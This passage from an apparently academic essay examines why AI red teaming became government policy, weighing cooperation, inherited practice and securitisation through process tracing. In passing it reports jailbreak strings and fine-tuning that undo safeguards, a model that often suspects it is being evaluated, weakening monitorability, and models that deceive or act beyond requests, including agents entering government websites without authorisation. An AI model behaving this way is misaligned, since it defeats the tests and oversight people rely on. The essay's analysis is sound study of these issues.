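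OpenAI staff made the related claim that NIST's work on guidelines drew partly on developers' methods. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy went further and wrote that the DEF CON contest "started as an industry collaboration with the White House". But the hackers who planned the contest say that the idea was theirs and that no company firmly committed until the White House was involved. If the hackers are right, the companies needed a push from the government as well as a shared interest.

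Scholars have been more cautious about this explanation. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), security studies researchers at Charles University in Prague, mention it only briefly in *Security practices in AI development*. They ask whether red teaming owes its role to "a successful public-private partnership on AI safety" or to securitisation, the process by which people come to treat something as a security matter. They argue for securitisation and do not examine the alternative. The case for cooperation therefore rests largely on participants' accounts of their own work.

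### How well the steps hold

There is good evidence that governments lacked access to models. Even after Britain set up an institute to test them, most of the main companies took months to let the institute see a model before release.

The companies' motives are also easy to document. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that a known red team could make a developer's safety claims more believable. Gillespie and colleagues add that business customers want chatbots that do not invent things, and that the first company to make its product reliable could capture the market. Red teaming also reassures governments and investors. When OpenAI announced its video generator Sora in early 2024, it featured its red teaming prominently on the launch page. But most of these motives are reasons to test and to advertise the testing, not to work with the government, since a customer who wants a reliable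 chatbot gains as much from good in-house testing as from a government partnership.

The explanation is weakest in its claim that exercises led to rules, because the dates do not fit. The companies promised to red-team their models weeks before the DEF CON contest, so its results could not have influenced the promise. The organisers' report on the contest appeared months after President Biden's executive order, so that report could not have influenced the order either.

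A defender of the argument can reply that the negotiations mattered more than the results. The White House needed approval from each company's leaders before it could announce the contest in May, and five of the seven companies that signed the July commitments also took part in the contest. Officials and executives had therefore already agreed on one kind of test, and promising to do more of it was an easy next step. This is plausible, but the overlap is weak evidence for it, because so few companies were building such models that any two lists of them would have been much alike.

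Later exercises add little evidence. The follow-up to NIST's pilot could have clearly shown an exercise improving official guidance, but the government never published the full report. Kennedy and his co-authors report that the results in Singapore supplied data for new testing tools that the government is developing, which is a useful outcome but not a new rule.

### Why not audits, licences or incident reports?

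Even if every step happened as described, the argument would explain how red teaming spread but not why the partners chose it. Had they chosen incident reporting, in which companies tell a shared body whenever a model causes harm, the same steps could have made that the rule instead. Companies had that information and governments also lacked it, a non-profit could have run the database, and its reporting form could have become the official one.

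These alternatives were well known, since Brundage and his co-authors had proposed audits and incident sharing alongside red teaming in 2020.

The best reply is that partners choose a tool they can all accept, and red teaming placed fewer demands on the companies than the main alternatives did. A licence lets a government refuse permission, and an audit can end with a finding that the company has broken a rule. Singh and colleagues explain that an external auditor must have no conflict of interest with the organisation it examines, whereas a red team succeeds by improving that organisation. Red teamers need to think independently, but they can work for the company they test. An audit, unlike red teaming, can also have a formal role in holding a company to account. Incident reports are made only after something has gone wrong, while a company that red-teams its model can find faults early,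 repair some of them and usually decide what to publish.

This reply fits the July commitments, which set no level of danger that would delay a release. But it does not explain the choice of red teaming in particular, because a company could just as comfortably have promised to run a fixed list of test questions and publish the scores.

The rival tools still had support three years later. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked the most important remaining work on AI security. They put sharing information about threats and incidents second, partnerships between government and private AI laboratories sixth, and methods for auditing AI companies seventh. The ranking covers only security, which is just part of what red teams test. Still, if these leaders were asking for partnerships in 2026, the ones that existed in 2023 were probably looser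 than the cooperation argument requires.

### Habits that moved into AI

Public and private partners could choose red teaming only if they already knew about it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh and colleagues, describes how it became available to them, drawing on interviews with 26 practitioners and participants and observations of three public events, starting with DEF CON in 2023. According to the paper, AI companies adopted ways of working that software and social media companies already used.

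AI red teaming took its methods partly from computer security and partly from social media. In computer security, companies had learned to hire hackers and pay bounties as they cut back their own testing before release. Social media platforms in the 2010s published far more material than their staff could check and needed cheaper ways to find offensive posts. Singh et al. point out that developers were already adapting such methods in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared.

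| Older practice | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Companies hire hackers and consultants for single projects | OpenAI invites experts to test DALL-E 2 (2022) |
| Social media companies pay contractors to judge posts | Anthropic pays crowdworkers to provoke its assistant and rate the results (2022) |
| Programs filter offensive posts | DeepMind has one model question another and a classifier score the replies (2022) |
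| Hackers compete to break into systems | Visitors to DEF CON compete to make chatbots misbehave (2023) |
| Users flag posts | Users press a "thumbs down" or "report" button in a chatbot |

This explanation requires only that people take a familiar routine into a new job, or that managers reuse an arrangement that has worked before. It does not require an agreement between governments and companies. Microsoft's first AI red teamers, for example, came from cybersecurity. In their 2018 report, Brundage and colleagues described red teaming as a "common tool in cybersecurity and military practice" and included the optional blue team of defenders. Mislove likewise described the DEF CON contest as a cybersecurity practice adapted to AI. The companies would probably have red-teamed their next models even if the White House had never called them, since several had started before it showed any interest.

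The evidence that AI red teaming inherited practices from older fields is stronger for computer security than for content moderation. People demonstrably moved from computer security into AI testing, whereas the evidence for content moderation is mostly resemblance. Gillespie and his co-authors note that user complaints and critical press coverage drove both social media moderation and AI red teaming. Under the same pressure, the two industries could each have adopted cheap contract labour without one learning from the other.

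A responsible-AI specialist whom Singh and his co-authors call Sam told them that a social media company moderates what its users write, while a chatbot's words come from the company's own model. He thought a chatbot's words should meet a higher standard because people may take them as statements by the company.

### What members of the public could change

In both explanations, outsiders take part in testing, but Singh and colleagues doubt that this gave them much power. At public events, people could test systems that companies had already built but had no direct say in systems still under development. The researchers compare this with flagging a post on social media, where a person's concern becomes one more label in a data set. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the study, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, was a partner in the DEF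 CON contest and had reason to praise it.

AI developers can answer that a model is never really finished, because the public's attacks help train the next one. The interviews offer limited support for this. An auditing specialist who had worked on one company's exercise heard that the company might use his team's prompts to update its safety filters, but he could not tell whether the filters or its content policy had changed as a result. A student at DEF CON, identified as Zuri, liked the idea of sharing power over AI but worried that the companies were "just harvesting data".

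In a related essay based on 28 interviews, researchers from the same project distinguish two uses of public feedback. Instrumental feedback improves a product, for example when a developer turns people's complaints into an error rate or a rule for the model. Deliberative feedback is part of public oversight, in which a bad answer starts a wider discussion about what such systems should do and who should control them. The essay connects this distinction to a 1920s argument between the American journalist Walter Lippmann and the American philosopher John Dewey. Lippmann thought modern life was too complicated for ordinary citizens to direct and preferred government by experts. Dewey replied that experts cannot serve people who have no chance to tell them what they need.

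The events reflect this difference. In Adversarial Nibbler, an online challenge that began in July 2023, participants looked for innocent-seeming prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. The challenge mainly produced a list of faults for developers to correct. A 2024 event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa gave more room to discussion of what AI might mean for Black residents. One participant asked a model about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black community in Georgia that now lies beneath a reservoir, and it could not answer. A safety filter cannot fix this gap, because it results from whose history people have written down. DEF CON combined the two approaches, with set tasks for the companies' benefit and a chance for thousands of visitors to learn how the models fail.

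The public was hardly a partner in the way the White House and the companies were. Participants supplied prompts and learned something in return, but they did not decide which models the companies would build or when to release them.

### Why 2023?

Inheritance explains why red teaming was available, but it cannot by itself explain why its status changed so suddenly. Companies had used bug bounties and paid moderators for years, but red teaming did not appear in a presidential order until 2023.

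Singh and colleagues argue that after the release of ChatGPT, journalists, researchers and industry leaders increasingly described AI as an opponent of society, which made red teaming, a method known for adversarial thinking, an "obvious" choice. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in development. In May, many industry leaders and academics signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. This argument explains the date, but only by adding a new cause, the perception of a threat, to the inherited habits. Practitioners often resisted that way of thinking, since much of their work concerned faults that appear in ordinary use. Sam disliked calling content tests "red-teaming" because the name "does cast our users as the adversary".

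Two other interviewees suggest an explanation that relies less on fear. Jasmine, who works on AI safety in industry, said that red teaming made up for the lack of good ways to evaluate generative models. Paras, a responsible-AI practitioner, said that red teaming "enjoys a lot of limelight" because anyone can understand its results. For example, a harmful picture is easy to show to somebody, even though it is hard to explain why the model produced it.

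In the spring of 2023, officials with little experience of AI suddenly needed a test that they could understand and explain to voters. On this reading, ChatGPT created that need, and the companies could meet it with red teaming because they were already in the habit of using it. But these interviewees knew red teaming from the testers' side, and their answers do not show what persuaded the officials who negotiated the commitments and drafted the order.

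## The explanation from security framing

The rival explanation, securitisation, is that people came to see AI as a security problem, and red teaming spread because it was already a recognised way of dealing with such problems. Political scientists have two main theories of how securitisation happens, and red teaming fits one much better than the other.

### Persuasion and routine

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver describe securitisation as persuasion. Someone with authority, usually a politician, tells an audience that something it values, such as the nation, faces a threat to its survival. If the audience agrees, the speaker can take measures that people would normally reject, such as acting in secret or setting aside the usual rules. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that, in this theory, the threat need not be real as long as the audience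 finds the description convincing.

Didier Bigo and his colleagues instead study the everyday work of police officers, border guards and other security professionals. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and colleagues, 2010) argues that scholars who study only speeches miss the equipment, skills and habits that security work depends on. One of its examples is the waiting zone at French airports. A refugee in the zone is standing on French soil but has not legally entered France, so the police can hold her for longer than they could hold a criminal suspect. Ordinary legislation created these zones, without any declaration of emergency.

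On this view, the professionals can make things look dangerous without planning to, simply by following the habits of their occupation and carrying them into other fields. Bigo writes of "(in)securitization" because he thinks the same routines produce both security and a sense of danger.

According to Balzacq and colleagues, a security tool has four features. First, it resembles other tools in some ways and differs in others. All the European Union's police and migration databases collect and exchange information, for example, but they hold different kinds of information for different lengths of time. Second, a tool comes with procedures and required skills, which determine who takes part and in what role. Third, it changes what public authorities do about a problem. Fourth, it reflects a particular idea of the threat and of the right response. A database that sorts travellers into categories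 reflects the belief that danger comes from certain kinds of traveller and that the authorities should trace them.

### From imperfect tests to official acceptance

Spelda and Stritecky apply this second theory to AI companies. They argue that the public and governments want a guarantee that models are safe, which alignment training and red teaming cannot provide. In their account, companies respond by running the tests anyway and announcing more safety research. This changes what people understand AI safety to mean, and governments then accept the companies' methods as sufficient. Their main example is President Biden's 2023 executive order.

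They make three arguments against alignment training. People who rate a model's replies are sometimes careless, biased or inconsistent. The program that learns to score replies from those ratings can learn the wrong thing from them. And a general-purpose model can do so many things that nobody could collect ratings on all the harmful ones. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the training is a good way to turn a language model into a usable chatbot, but that this is not the same as making it safe.

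Red teaming is supposed to find whatever the training missed. The explanation for why it cannot find everything is adapted from an argument about ordinary software by Symons and Horner, who call the problem the "path-complexity catastrophe". Each yes-or-no decision in a program can double the number of possible routes through it, so a program with n independent decisions has 2ⁿ routes. For 100 decisions, that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ routes, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years to test them all. Doubling the computer's speed would allow for only one more decision in the same time.

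Testers therefore try a sample of the routes and use it to estimate how reliable the whole program is. The estimate depends on an assumption about where the errors are. A modest sample gives a fair idea of how many errors there are if they are spread evenly, but it will show none if they are all on routes that no one tested. Only complete testing, which is impossible, would show how the errors are distributed.

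A language model has the same problem with its inputs. If its vocabulary contains 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but testers can't ignore them. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which an automated search found strings of text that, when added to a forbidden request, made a model answer it. The same strings worked on several models. Other researchers found that fewer than 100 training examples could undo a model's alignment training, so a red team's results may not apply to a model that a customer has trained further.

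This is a strong argument against anyone who claims that a red-teamed model is certain to be safe. It is a weaker argument against governments relying on red teaming, because it applies equally to the software in aircraft and hospitals. Regulators approve that software even though not every path through it has been tested. They ask whether the remaining risk is low enough, and it can be low enough even when safety cannot be guaranteed.

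The next step concerns what companies say. According to Spelda and Stritecky, companies quietly acknowledge that their methods fall short and promise that research will solve the problem. Some of these promises are vague, such as a 2023 announcement by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, while Anthropic's point to research that already exists. The announcements are more convincing because the companies also run real tests. Spelda and Stritecky match this activity to the four features of a security tool:

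| Feature of a security tool | Counterpart in AI development |
|---|---|
| Common and distinctive characteristics | Alignment training learns from human preferences, through a program that scores replies |
| Procedures, skills and roles | Experts and crowdworkers look for the gaps that training left |
| A change in what authorities do | Governments adopt policies on AI that support the companies' account of safe development |
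| An idea of the threat and the response | The public sees AI as a responsible innovation that companies are making safe |

The last row fits badly because, in the original theory, a tool spreads an idea of what is dangerous, while here the companies are spreading the idea that their product is safe. A defender could answer that Bigo's theory is about managing unease, and that reassurance is one way to manage it. But a company's efforts to calm people's fears about its product could be explained as public relations, without any theory of security.

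The final step in the explanation, official acceptance, is the weakest. Spelda and Stritecky say that the 2023 order accepted alignment training and red teaming as sufficient for AI safety. But the order covered powerful models regardless of their safeguards, and it commissioned official guidelines and tests. Officials would have had little reason to do either if they had thought the companies' methods were sufficient.

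Spelda and Stritecky also first cite the order, with the EU's AI Act, as an example of the official demand for guarantees that drives companies to adopt security practices, and later cite it as a result of those practices. Both could be true if officials and companies influenced each other over time, but the paper does not trace how this happened. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were all red-teaming their models in 2022, before either the order or the Act was final.

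### What tests could show by 2026

Later evidence strongly supports the claim that testing cannot guarantee safety, and also shows that safeguards can improve. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, red teamers at the AI Security Institute needed minutes to find a general way past one generation of safeguards and several hours, about 40 times as long, for a later generation. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

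A year later, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), on the oversight of AI agents, reported a problem that the software analogy does not cover. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Ordinary software does not detect whether it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in actual use, and then even a very large number of tests would give a misleading result.

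Suppose that a model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does. Out of 300 tests, only about 12 would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If it behaved well in all 300, a tester who took every test at face value would rule out a failure rate above about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. The 12 informative tests rule out only rates above about 22%. This example is deliberately pessimistic, since a model may notice a test and behave no differently. The institute's figure also comes from tests of the model's own conduct, so it is little evidence of how well the model resists a jailbreak.

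Anthropic has tried to measure how often such suspicions matter. Its investigators looked at signs of the model's internal state, and a judge scored each test conversation from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that this awareness was linked to a specific choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for the change.

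Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report is mainly about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It puts less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training, and describes the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

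The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Spelda and Stritecky describe this kind of gap between a company's tools and its public image. The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed passages. They say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

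Outsiders still had no agreed way to check such claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the published alignment tests. Brundage and his co-authors had asked developers to make verifiable claims in 2020, but six years later companies were still not making them on this subject.

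But the 2026 evidence counts against the idea that governments accept the tests as sufficient. AISI, part of the British government, says that "alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee how their agents will behave, and it mentions an incident during its own testing. In the technical report behind AISI's post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI continues to test models anyway, so officials can evidently find red teaming useful without believing that it proves a model safe.

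### Terms borrowed from safety engineering

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, also accuse AI developers of making their products look safer than they are, but they focus on vocabulary. They argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (April 2025) that developers took terms with exact meanings in safety engineering and used them more loosely, a habit they call "safety revisionism".

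The explanation begins with how engineers decide that a machine is safe enough. Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, later developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. He separated the technical question of how large a risk is, which experts could answer, from the political question of how much risk people will accept, which experts should not decide in a democracy. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life. Engineers can then test a design against such a limit. For example, at the strictest of four standard levels for safety equipment, the equipment may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure.

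According to Khlaaf and Myers West, no democratic process has set such limits for AI, so developers set their own and describe them in borrowed words:

| Term | Meaning in engineering or computer security | Meaning in AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Protection of people, the environment and important assets from harm by a system | Whether a model follows human intentions, and whether its abilities could spread widely |
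| Safety case | A structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting | A source of targets, or a general argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe |
| Red teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect intruders and respond | A search for harmful replies, which developers then use to adjust the model |

They think that what AI developers call red teaming is closer to stress-testing, in which engineers give a system extreme inputs to see how it fails. Their larger complaint is that red teams usually test a model with no particular use in mind. Aviation authorities certify a specific design against requirements for its type, because a test of vehicles in general would be meaningless. Similarly, a chatbot's record of refusing harmful requests is very weak evidence that it can safely help an army choose targets.

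Spelda and Stritecky reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They recommend using more small models built for a single task, such as an 8-billion-parameter model that LinkedIn developed to match candidates with jobs. Testers would have less behaviour to cover, and the agency that already regulates a field could oversee the models used in it.

Khlaaf and Myers West are persuasive about safety cases, which had a settled meaning before AI companies adopted the term, but less persuasive about red teaming. The Defense Science Board was already using "red teaming" loosely in 2003, so AI developers did not inherit one strict meaning and then loosen it. The paper is also mainly about military uses of AI. It explains how a familiar word can make a test sound stricter than it is. This might well have misled an official, but the paper does not identify anyone misled while drafting the 2023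 order.

They also argue that developers use the idea of an arms race with China to justify putting AI into military systems quickly, with weaker checks. If they are right, treating AI as a security matter could reduce testing as easily as increase it.

### Twenty-five texts about danger

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for securitisation in 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical and scientific groups, and two news organisations, CNN and *The New York Times*. They marked passages with 30 labels, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each label occurred and which ones occurred together.

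The study sorted the texts into three categories: threat, risk and normal politics. A text about a threat names an enemy or an immediate danger and calls for exceptional measures. A text about risk describes harm that might happen and calls for precautions. A text in the normal politics category presents a problem as something to weigh against other aims and settle by compromise. The threat category is close to Buzan and Wæver's theory.

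Biden's order belonged mostly in the second category. "Risk" made up 42% of its labels and "regulation" 20%, while "militarization" made up less than 2%. By contrast, "militarization" made up nearly 11% of the labels and "regulation" about 3% in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. That report referred to China 696 times. Most of the technical and scientific texts named humanity as the thing in danger. The 2023 statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war was one of the few that the researchers classed as being about a threat to humanity.

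Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still saw the order as partly exceptional, because it named national security as one of the things to protect and treated AI differently from other risks. But they thought the order's reporting requirement, which covered red-team results, could easily belong to normal politics. Drug makers and aircraft manufacturers also have to report test results, without anyone first declaring an emergency.

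This is a serious problem for any explanation based on alarming speeches. But the comparison with medicines is less exact, because Biden based the order on a national-defence law, the Defense Production Act. Counting labels would probably miss this, because a single reference to a statute can matter more than dozens of mentions of risk.

The sample is also small, and the researchers picked government reports that explicitly discussed national security, technological risks or emerging threats. The study therefore cannot show how much of the government's writing about AI treats it as dangerous, and is more useful for comparing texts within the sample. It does not examine red teaming separately, so it cannot show whether alarm about AI made officials choose that method.

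### Does the argument explain red teaming?

Spelda and Stritecky show convincingly that red teaming helps companies improve their products and reassure the public, but they do not show that governments adopted it for that reason. Red teaming also gave officials information about models they could not otherwise examine, which could explain their decision just as well.

Finding out which benefit mattered to officials would require evidence of what they read, whom they met and which alternatives they rejected. Spelda and Stritecky collected no drafting records, conducted no interviews and report that they generated no new data. They base their interpretation on published research and company announcements, which is reasonable for proposing an explanation but not enough to establish one.

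The subjects of the early tests also count against this explanation. In its 2022 experiment, DeepMind looked mainly for offensive replies, the experts who tested DALL-E 2 worried about biased pictures, and most of the papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed dealt with contested harms such as hate speech. If fear of weapons and hackers had created AI red teaming, one would expect the early tests to focus on those threats.

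Security explains the later choice of subjects much better. Biden's order left bias out of its first reporting duty, and the renamed British and American institutes and Trump's 2026 order continued this shift towards security. So security concerns may have determined which red-team results governments wanted, even if companies had adopted red teaming for other reasons.

A follower of Bigo would say that these objections apply mainly to Buzan and Wæver. Bigo's version does not require a speech about an emergency, so it does not matter that Biden's order used the language of risk management. It also does not require companies to intend anything, since Balzacq and colleagues hold that people can act towards a goal without consciously planning to. A security specialist who moves to an AI company and tests a chatbot for racist replies brings her old habits with her, including treating the user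 as an attacker. Sam, the specialist Singh and colleagues interviewed, made the same complaint about the term "red-teaming".

This reply answers the objection about bias, but it makes the theory harder to test. If securitisation can happen without alarm, without intention and in work on subjects unrelated to security, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. The theory also becomes hard to distinguish from Singh and colleagues' simpler account, which relies only on inherited habits.

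Bigo's theory does add a claim about power. Balzacq and colleagues argue that security professionals gain authority from their specialist knowledge, because it lets them define what counts as a danger and whom to watch. In AI, the equivalent would be testers coming to decide which harms matter and how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West believe this has already happened, and that developers now make decisions that belong to elected governments. The EU's code of practice supports their view in one respect, since it lets companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, though it requires companies to justify those criteria.

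## What evidence would tell the explanations apart

Cooperation, inherited habits and security framing all fit the broad outline of events, so another general argument for any of them would settle little. A detail that should exist if one explanation is right, but not if another is, would be more useful. Political scientists use a method called process tracing to find and weigh such details in a single case.

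### How process tracing works

*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines process tracing as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence" in light of a researcher's questions and hypotheses. The researcher describes how things stood at several moments, works out what should have happened in between if each hypothesis were true, and then looks for evidence of it in documents, dates and testimony. In one of Collier's examples, Tannenwald argued that the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after 1945 because horror at the first bombs had grown into a taboo that policymakers accepted. To test this, she first had to use official papers, memoirs and biographies to establish that people had felt such horror and how widespread it was.

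Some evidence counts for much more than other evidence. In *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, Van Evera judges a prediction by its certainty and uniqueness. A prediction is certain if it must come true whenever the explanation is right, and unique if no other known explanation would lead to it. Combining these two qualities gives four tests. In the table, the first two examples are based on his, and the other two are invented.

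| Test | Example from a murder case | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop (certain, not unique) | Was the suspect in town that day? | It survives | It is finished |
| Smoking gun (unique, not certain) | Was the suspect holding a smoking gun just after the shot? | Strong support | Somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive (both) | Does clear film of the shooting show the suspect's face? | Confirmed, and its rivals are finished | It is finished |
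| Straw in the wind (neither) | Had the suspect quarrelled with the victim? | Slightly stronger | Slightly weaker |

Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because the same fact can serve as a different test depending on what the researcher already knows. Mahoney adds that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is serious doubt about them. Such doubt is common in the history of red teaming, much of which comes from participants' recollections. Bennett (2014) points out in *Process Tracing with Bayes* that even an undisputed smoking gun does not exclude other explanations.

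A policy can have several causes, so more than one explanation of it may be correct. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, calls mutually exclusive explanations "exceedingly rare" in social science. She reanalysed a well-known study of the Fashoda crisis, a colonial confrontation between Britain and France in 1898. When she stopped assuming that only one explanation could be true, the same evidence sometimes led to contradictory conclusions.

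A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a researcher thinks that the government would keep its testing rules secret with 90% probability if security framing drove the policy, and with 30% probability if only cooperation did. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation after she learns that the rules are secret:

P(explanation | secrecy) = P(secrecy | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(secrecy)

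If she gives each explanation a 50% chance and assumes that only one can be true, the probability of cooperation falls to 25%. If she adds a third possibility that both causes mattered, gives all three an equal chance, and puts the probability of secrecy at 90% in the mixed case too, the probability that cooperation played some part falls only from 67% to 57%. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier recommends Bayesian methods, which treat the strength of a test as a matter of degree.

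Each explanation may also apply to a different period. Inherited habits could explain why companies were red-teaming their models in 2022, cooperation could explain why the White House turned to red teaming in 2023, and security framing could explain why officials narrowed the tests in 2025. It is therefore better to ask why each step happened than to ask only why red teaming spread.

### What each explanation would lead one to expect

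Bigo's version of securitisation fits almost any outcome, so "security framing" in the table means that officials adopted red teaming because they saw AI as a threat. The last row also covers the claim that the tests are pure theatre.

| Point | Cooperation | Inheritance | Security framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed red teaming first | Companies, officials and non-profits with a shared problem | People who knew it from another field | Officials or experts warning of a threat |
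| Which offices took it up | Those that work with industry on science and standards | Those that already ran red teams | Intelligence, defence and homeland security |
| Which harms testers looked for | A mixture that suited all the partners | Whatever company testers already looked for | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Who saw the results | All the partners, and usually the public | The company first, others after time for repairs | Cleared officials and a few chosen firms |
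| Whether companies continued once a duty ended | Yes, including tests shared with governments | Yes, at least in-house | Only while officials still saw a threat |
| Whether a bad result stopped a release | Sometimes, under limits the partners had agreed | Sometimes, as with any faulty product | Yes, on government orders; never, if the tests are theatre |

The evidence in the first row is almost useless for telling the explanations apart, because we would expect to see it under all three. The 2018 report that called for red teaming AI came from a mixed group of academics, company staff and civil-society researchers, which fits the cooperation argument. It borrowed the method from computer security and the armed forces, which fits inheritance, and its subject was the malicious use of AI, which fits security framing.

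### Checking the record

The collapse and rescue of the 2023 DEF CON event is more informative, because the companies' interest fell and rose again within a few months. ChatGPT's release made the companies less keen to take part, when it should have made them keener if a shared problem were enough to bring partners together. According to the AI Village account, the industry was "in a real sense 'under attack'" from people publishing jailbreaks, and at that point this feeling of threat was keeping companies out of a red-team exercise.

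The rescue supports the cooperation argument better. Scale AI agreed to take part at the end of February, before the trial with students in Texas. The model developers became much more interested after the trial, and the firm agreements followed once the White House science office was involved.

The organisers also inherited a lot, including the medical-device lab's plan and a disclosure process modelled on the one for software flaws. Scale was a convenient host because it already did rating work for most of the developers and stored similar access keys for that work.

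Cooperation therefore passes a hoop test as an explanation of the contest, since it would have failed if the companies had signed up without help from officials or non-profits. This evidence supports it moderately, though the details come from one organiser's recollections. The evidence gives much less support to cooperation as an explanation of the later rules. Van Evera suggests imagining how history would have gone with one element changed. If SeedAI's founder had never met the organiser, the contest would probably not have taken place, but the big developers would still have had red teams that July, and the White House could still have asked them for promises.

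Officials at the science office liked the contest because it matched their AI Bill of Rights, which deals with matters such as discrimination and privacy. Fear of hostile states or terrorists would not have given them that reason, so security is a much weaker explanation of the contest. It is harder to say what this implies for Biden's executive order. The order relied on a defence statute and left bias out of its first reporting duty, so people with other priorities may have drafted those parts. The science office's motive therefore makes security only a slightly weaker explanation of the order.

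The best available clue to the order's origin is its definition of red teaming. Wang (2026) argues that different causes usually leave different features in an outcome, so a researcher can examine the outcome for signs of its origin. The long phrases that the order shares with the 2020 report are nearly conclusive evidence of inheritance. They are less useful for distinguishing inheritance from cooperation, because a company could have supplied them.

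The drafters' changes to the wording add a little evidence for cooperation over security framing, because anyone who thought of AI mainly as a security threat had little reason to remove the attacker from the definition. But a few words are too little to support a strong conclusion.

The period between January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order, and Trump's own order of June 2026 is an imperfect natural experiment. Companies kept testing after the duty to report red-team results ended, but Biden's order had not clearly required tests, and the European duty to test began in August 2025. That leaves a little over six months without a duty to test or report, and companies already knew the European duty was coming. Officials in Washington and London also kept describing AI as a security matter, so supporters of the security-framing explanation would also have expected testing to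 continue.

In-house testing during those months is therefore weak evidence. The companies' continued willingness to let government staff test their models is slightly better evidence. It gives the cooperation explanation a little support, because inherited habits alone would not lead a company to invite officials in.

The unpublished 2026 framework is the best evidence for security framing. It concerns hacking, the NSA's director decides which models it covers, and the tests are classified, so it matches three rows of the security column. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also notes that the order sets no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who receive models early.

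This is close to conclusive evidence about 2026, though it doesn't rule out cooperation that year, because companies take part voluntarily and selected firms benefit from early access. It doesn't help explain the original adoption in 2023, because a framework written three years later cannot have caused it.

The federation's proposed remedy could provide a further test. Government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the assessments without depending on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and federal agencies would still make the final decisions. The remedy would not require publishing the test questions, so officials could not justify rejecting it on grounds of secrecy alone, though they might reasonably object to the extra time and expense.

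### The model OpenAI held back

The last row of the table had little evidence behind it until 28 September 2026, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company confirmed the report that day. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond people's requests without checking back for instructions.

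OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 contradicts the claim that safety tests are purely for show, because if they were, a company would never let a bad result spoil a launch. The decision was also costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

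A sceptic could answer that OpenAI held back the model for show. The company had good reason to look careful. AI executives were due to meet Trump the next day, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report in Japan Today. The week before, OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Jackson expects people to call the decision a publicity stunt but doubts it, because many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers and investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The news also came out through a newspaper. A company seeking publicity would more likely have announced the decision itself, though companies do sometimes leak.

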